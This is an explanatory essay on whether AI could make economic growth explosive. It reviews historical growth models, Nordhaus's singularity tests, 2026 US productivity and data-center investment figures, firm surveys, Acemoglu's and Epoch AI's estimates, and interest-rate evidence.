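World population took more than 1,000 years to double after the year 1, but only about 40 years to double after 1960. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with two assumptions. Everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and ideas are non-rival, so technology improves in proportion to the number of people alive. Before the modern era, better technology also produced more people rather than richer ones, because population grew until income fell back to subsistence. Together, the assumptions give

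growth rate of P = b × P

where P is population and b is a constant. A population that doubles then grows twice as fast, which is explosive growth. The table shows rounded population estimates of the kind Kremer used and the growth rates they imply.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 million | 0.25% |
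| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million | 0.6% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960 to 2020 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% |

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from each other. By 1500, the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

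David Roodman extended the argument from population to output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and its median path reached infinity in 2047. He did not treat that date as a forecast, and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted.

An older exercise shows how such curves fail. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to population estimates, roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years until November 2026. It gave 6.7 billion people for 2000, close to the actual 6.1 billion, but 26 billion for 2020, more than three times the actual number. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the world had a little over 8 billion people.

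#### Doubts about the early data

The numbers for the distant past are mostly guesses. The table's estimates imply growth of 0.04% a year in the first millennium. A United Nations series has population rising from about 300 million in the year 1 to 310 million in 1000, or 0.003% a year, less than a tenth as fast. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data are too poor to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and then of industry, with fairly steady growth in between. If growth came in jumps, a curve fitted to all of history is of little use for predicting when the next one will come.

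The acceleration since 1500 is much better documented, but it ended. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1% a year, while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for more than a century. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the same theory explains both the acceleration and its end. Once higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, extra output no longer produced extra inventors, so growth should have stopped accelerating. The theory also implies that long-run output growth should be close to the fastest rates of population growth, around 3% a year, as it has been.

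Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would restore the old feedback, because extra output could buy digital workers as it once supported more people. That step can't be tested against history, since no economy has ever been able to buy workers of this kind. They also give some weight to the rival view that institutions such as property rights and stable government explain growth better than population size does.

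### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked in recent data for signs that computing was about to make growth accelerate without limit. In his analysis, this outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution. If information is a good enough substitute for other goods, or information capital for other inputs, the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate.

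On the demand side, consumers would spend a growing share of their money on information goods as those goods became cheaper. On the supply side, productivity growth would rise, capital would take a growing share of income, and computers and software would make up a growing share of the capital stock. Wages would also rise faster, because each worker would have much more capital.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. A few indicators moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that he put any singularity on the order of a century away. His data end before generative AI, so the table compares some of his indicators with recent US figures.

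| Indicator | Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent US figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019 |
| Labor's share of income | Falls toward zero | 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Mix of investment | Shifts to information capital | Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, while other private investment has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% |
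| Wages | Grow faster and faster | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in a year |
| Price of information capital | Keeps falling | Prices of memory chips and some other data-center inputs have risen |

The first three rows support the singularity more than they would have in 2021. But labor's share has been falling for decades, and even if it kept falling by half a point a year, it would take 86 years to reach 10%. The wage and price rows are evidence against the singularity. Memory-chip prices are rising, as the hardware-software model predicts when demand for hardware exceeds supply, whereas Nordhaus's supply-side argument relies on information capital getting cheaper.

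### US growth and productivity in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One strong quarter is weak evidence of a change in trend, because quarterly growth varies widely. In 2025, the rate was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

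Output per hour worked is a better guide because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the whole year (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). BLS published its third-quarter estimate before BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, so BLS may raise its productivity figure too.

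Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle. If the faster pace lasted, output per hour would double in 32 years instead of 47. But the period began three years before ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects earlier causes and that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

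### Building data centers and using AI

Building AI data centers raises GDP whether or not anyone gets useful work from them, but this spending on hardware can end. The gains that matter for long-run growth come when firms use AI to produce more with the same inputs.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that data centers and their equipment cost about $840 billion a year, a larger share of GDP than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Spending above its earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. He ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without this extra spending and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by then, because he assumes that 75% of it goes to imports, mostly chips and computers, and imports don't add to US output. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, which encourages people to spend, doubles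 the effect to about 0.6%.

CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) quotes an estimate by Capital Economics that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about as much in 2026. Over two years, that is roughly twice Furman's figure for the spending alone, and the estimates may differ because they treat imports and interest rates differently. In the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips roughly offset investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

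The imports do count toward world growth, because a chip made in Taiwan is part of Taiwan's output. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so even the whole 1.3% would be about 0.3% of world output.

AI investment could also slow. Capital Economics calculates that AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify spending at this pace, and it considers that much revenue very unlikely. It estimates that a 10% yearly fall in AI investment would take about 0.1 percentage points off GDP growth. Furman calculates that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year if the data-center boom and the share-price gains both disappeared. Neither scenario would change the long-run growth rate much.

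#### What firms report

Surveys of firms come closer to measuring the gains from use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of firms in those countries had adopted AI, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

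The same executives, most of whom had seen no effect from AI, expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecast amounts to just under half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, which is useful but far from a tenfold acceleration.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that AI adoption among typical US firms was widespread but shallow. Executives reported gains, especially in finance and high-skill services, but the measured gains were smaller. The benefits seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs.

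Economists who look for AI's effect on productivity in economy-wide data get unstable results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman found no link between the two across the economy but productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI raises productivity in their main model, but the result was less robust in an alternative model. The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so both studies had to measure it indirectly.

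### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

The best-known low estimate came from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in some tasks raises economy-wide productivity by the size of the saving times those tasks' share of GDP. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. Early experiments with chatbots suggested labor savings of about 27%, or 14.4% of total costs in those tasks. Multiplying the three gives

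0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%

Acemoglu lowered his estimate of how much AI would raise total factor productivity to a total of 0.53% over ten years, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check.

The same formula gives very different results depending on the inputs. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose other values from the literature and got gains between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Doubling each of Acemoglu's three inputs multiplies his result by eight, to 5.3% over the decade, or about half a point a year.

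His inputs describe the chatbots of 2023, which, unlike today's AI agents, could not carry out long programming jobs on their own. The estimate is therefore out of date as a forecast of what AI can do, although it is consistent with the small gains firms have reported so far. The formula also leaves out AI that speeds up research or takes on more tasks over time, so it could not produce explosive growth whatever the inputs.

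### How GATE gets from compute to growth

Epoch AI's GATE model starts instead with spending on chips. Investment pays for chips and research, which together determine effective compute. The compute used to train AI sets the share of tasks it can do, and the compute used to run it sets the number of digital workers available for those tasks. The resulting labor combines with capital to produce output, part of which pays for more compute.

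How quickly AI can take over tasks depends largely on how much more compute it needs to automate each additional share of them. If each tenfold increase in effective training compute automates another 10% of tasks, and effective compute grows tenfold every year, AI can do half of all tasks in five years. If each 10% takes a thousandfold increase instead, reaching half takes 15 years. Nobody has observed this relationship beyond the tasks that AI does today.

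In Epoch AI's publicized simulations, growth rises far above historical rates while people still do many of the tasks, and the best policy is to invest trillions of dollars a year in AI. This is partly because the model calculates what an ideal planner would do, knowing in advance how much compute automation requires. Real investors don't know that, and they can't collect all the benefits of their research. The model has optional settings for both problems, and Epoch AI expects uncertainty to make investment and automation more gradual. Actual spending is lower than the planner's, which could mean that investors are too cautious or that the model overestimates what compute can do.

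GATE's results also depend on whether displaced workers are assumed to move smoothly into the remaining tasks or leave work for good. In the earlier example with 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, output rose a hundredfold under the first assumption and tenfold under the second. Users can add a fixed input, such as land, that slows growth later. The model leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, data shortages and the invention of new tasks. It can represent differences between physical and cognitive work only to a limited extent, so its projections are little help in estimating how long robots would take to catch up.

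### Forecasts of growth under advanced AI

Forecasters disagree by far more than their models' margins of error. In a 2021 review, Tom Davidson estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth (more than 30% a year) this century, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu are considerably more confident than he was, since they estimate about even odds after allowing for the chance that widespread automation never happens.

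Most economists expect much less. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median economist expected US growth to stay in the low single digits even if AI progressed rapidly. The two groups use words like "advanced" differently. A forecaster who imagines software that does office work has reason to predict a modest gain, while one who imagines machines that can do every job is forecasting the effects of a different technology.

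### What long-term interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a check that doesn't depend on surveys. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them high interest rates. In the standard formula,

r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is growth in consumption per person. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it is 31%. A serious risk of extinction would also raise rates, since saving for a future one may not live to see makes little sense.

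Yields on inflation-protected US government bonds were roughly 2% to 2.7% in 2025. Chow and his co-authors concluded from similarly low rates that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Rates have since faced upward pressure, but Furman attributes this to extra demand in an economy already near full employment. That is a simpler explanation than expectations of explosive growth.

The test is weaker against moderate probabilities than it looks. Suppose consumption per person grows 2% a year for ten years, then either continues at that pace or jumps to 30% a year for the next 20. The table shows the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, using the same ρ and γ.

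| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | Yield on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A payment from a 30-year bond is worth almost nothing to people who have become hundreds of times richer, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on what investors expect if explosive growth doesn't happen. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds less than half a percentage point to the yield, which ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing could hide. Low rates therefore suggest that investors don't think explosive growth is likely within 30 years, but they may still think it possible, and they could be wrong.

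### Telling slow diffusion from a lasting limit

Productivity gains from AI have been small so far. This may be because firms are slow to reorganize around it, in which case larger gains will come later, or because tasks that AI can't do hold back output however widely firms use it.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity but note that economies have been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. In US factories, electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in 1899 and more than half 20 years later. An eventual 15% gain in productivity from AI would add 1.4 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years, but less than half a point a year if it took 30.

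National statistics will distinguish these cases only slowly. If productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for other reasons, detecting a lasting half-point increase takes around 16 years of data. But growth of 30% a year would be obvious within a year.

Firms that already use AI heavily can show earlier whether slow diffusion or a lasting limit is holding back the gains. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the average is a poor guide to what heavy use can achieve. If slow diffusion is the problem, the heaviest users should keep increasing their lead in output as they reorganize, and later adopters should follow the same path. If there is a lasting limit, the heaviest users' gains should level off even as the AI they use improves. The software developers who wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software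 may be an early case of such a limit, though a few years of data can't show whether they will find ways around the review bottleneck.

Prices and pay should also differ depending on whether the limit lasts. If it does, Baumol's cost disease should raise the price of the tasks that people still do, and AI's share of spending should fall as AI gets cheaper. If AI can replace that work after all, its share should keep rising. If memory-chip prices fall once new factories open, the hardware shortage was a delay in building. If demand keeps exceeding supply even as supply grows, hardware is the scarce input.

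AI companies hold the data that would show whether AI research is speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If AI's share of advances rose while algorithms improved no faster, that would suggest a bottleneck elsewhere in research.

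Politics could make all of these tests harder to interpret. After the Democrats' gains in the 2026 midterm elections, economists and investors quoted by CBS News expect data centers to become slower and more expensive to build. A change in the law could end a slowdown caused by construction bans, but in the growth figures that slowdown would look much like one caused by a physical shortage.
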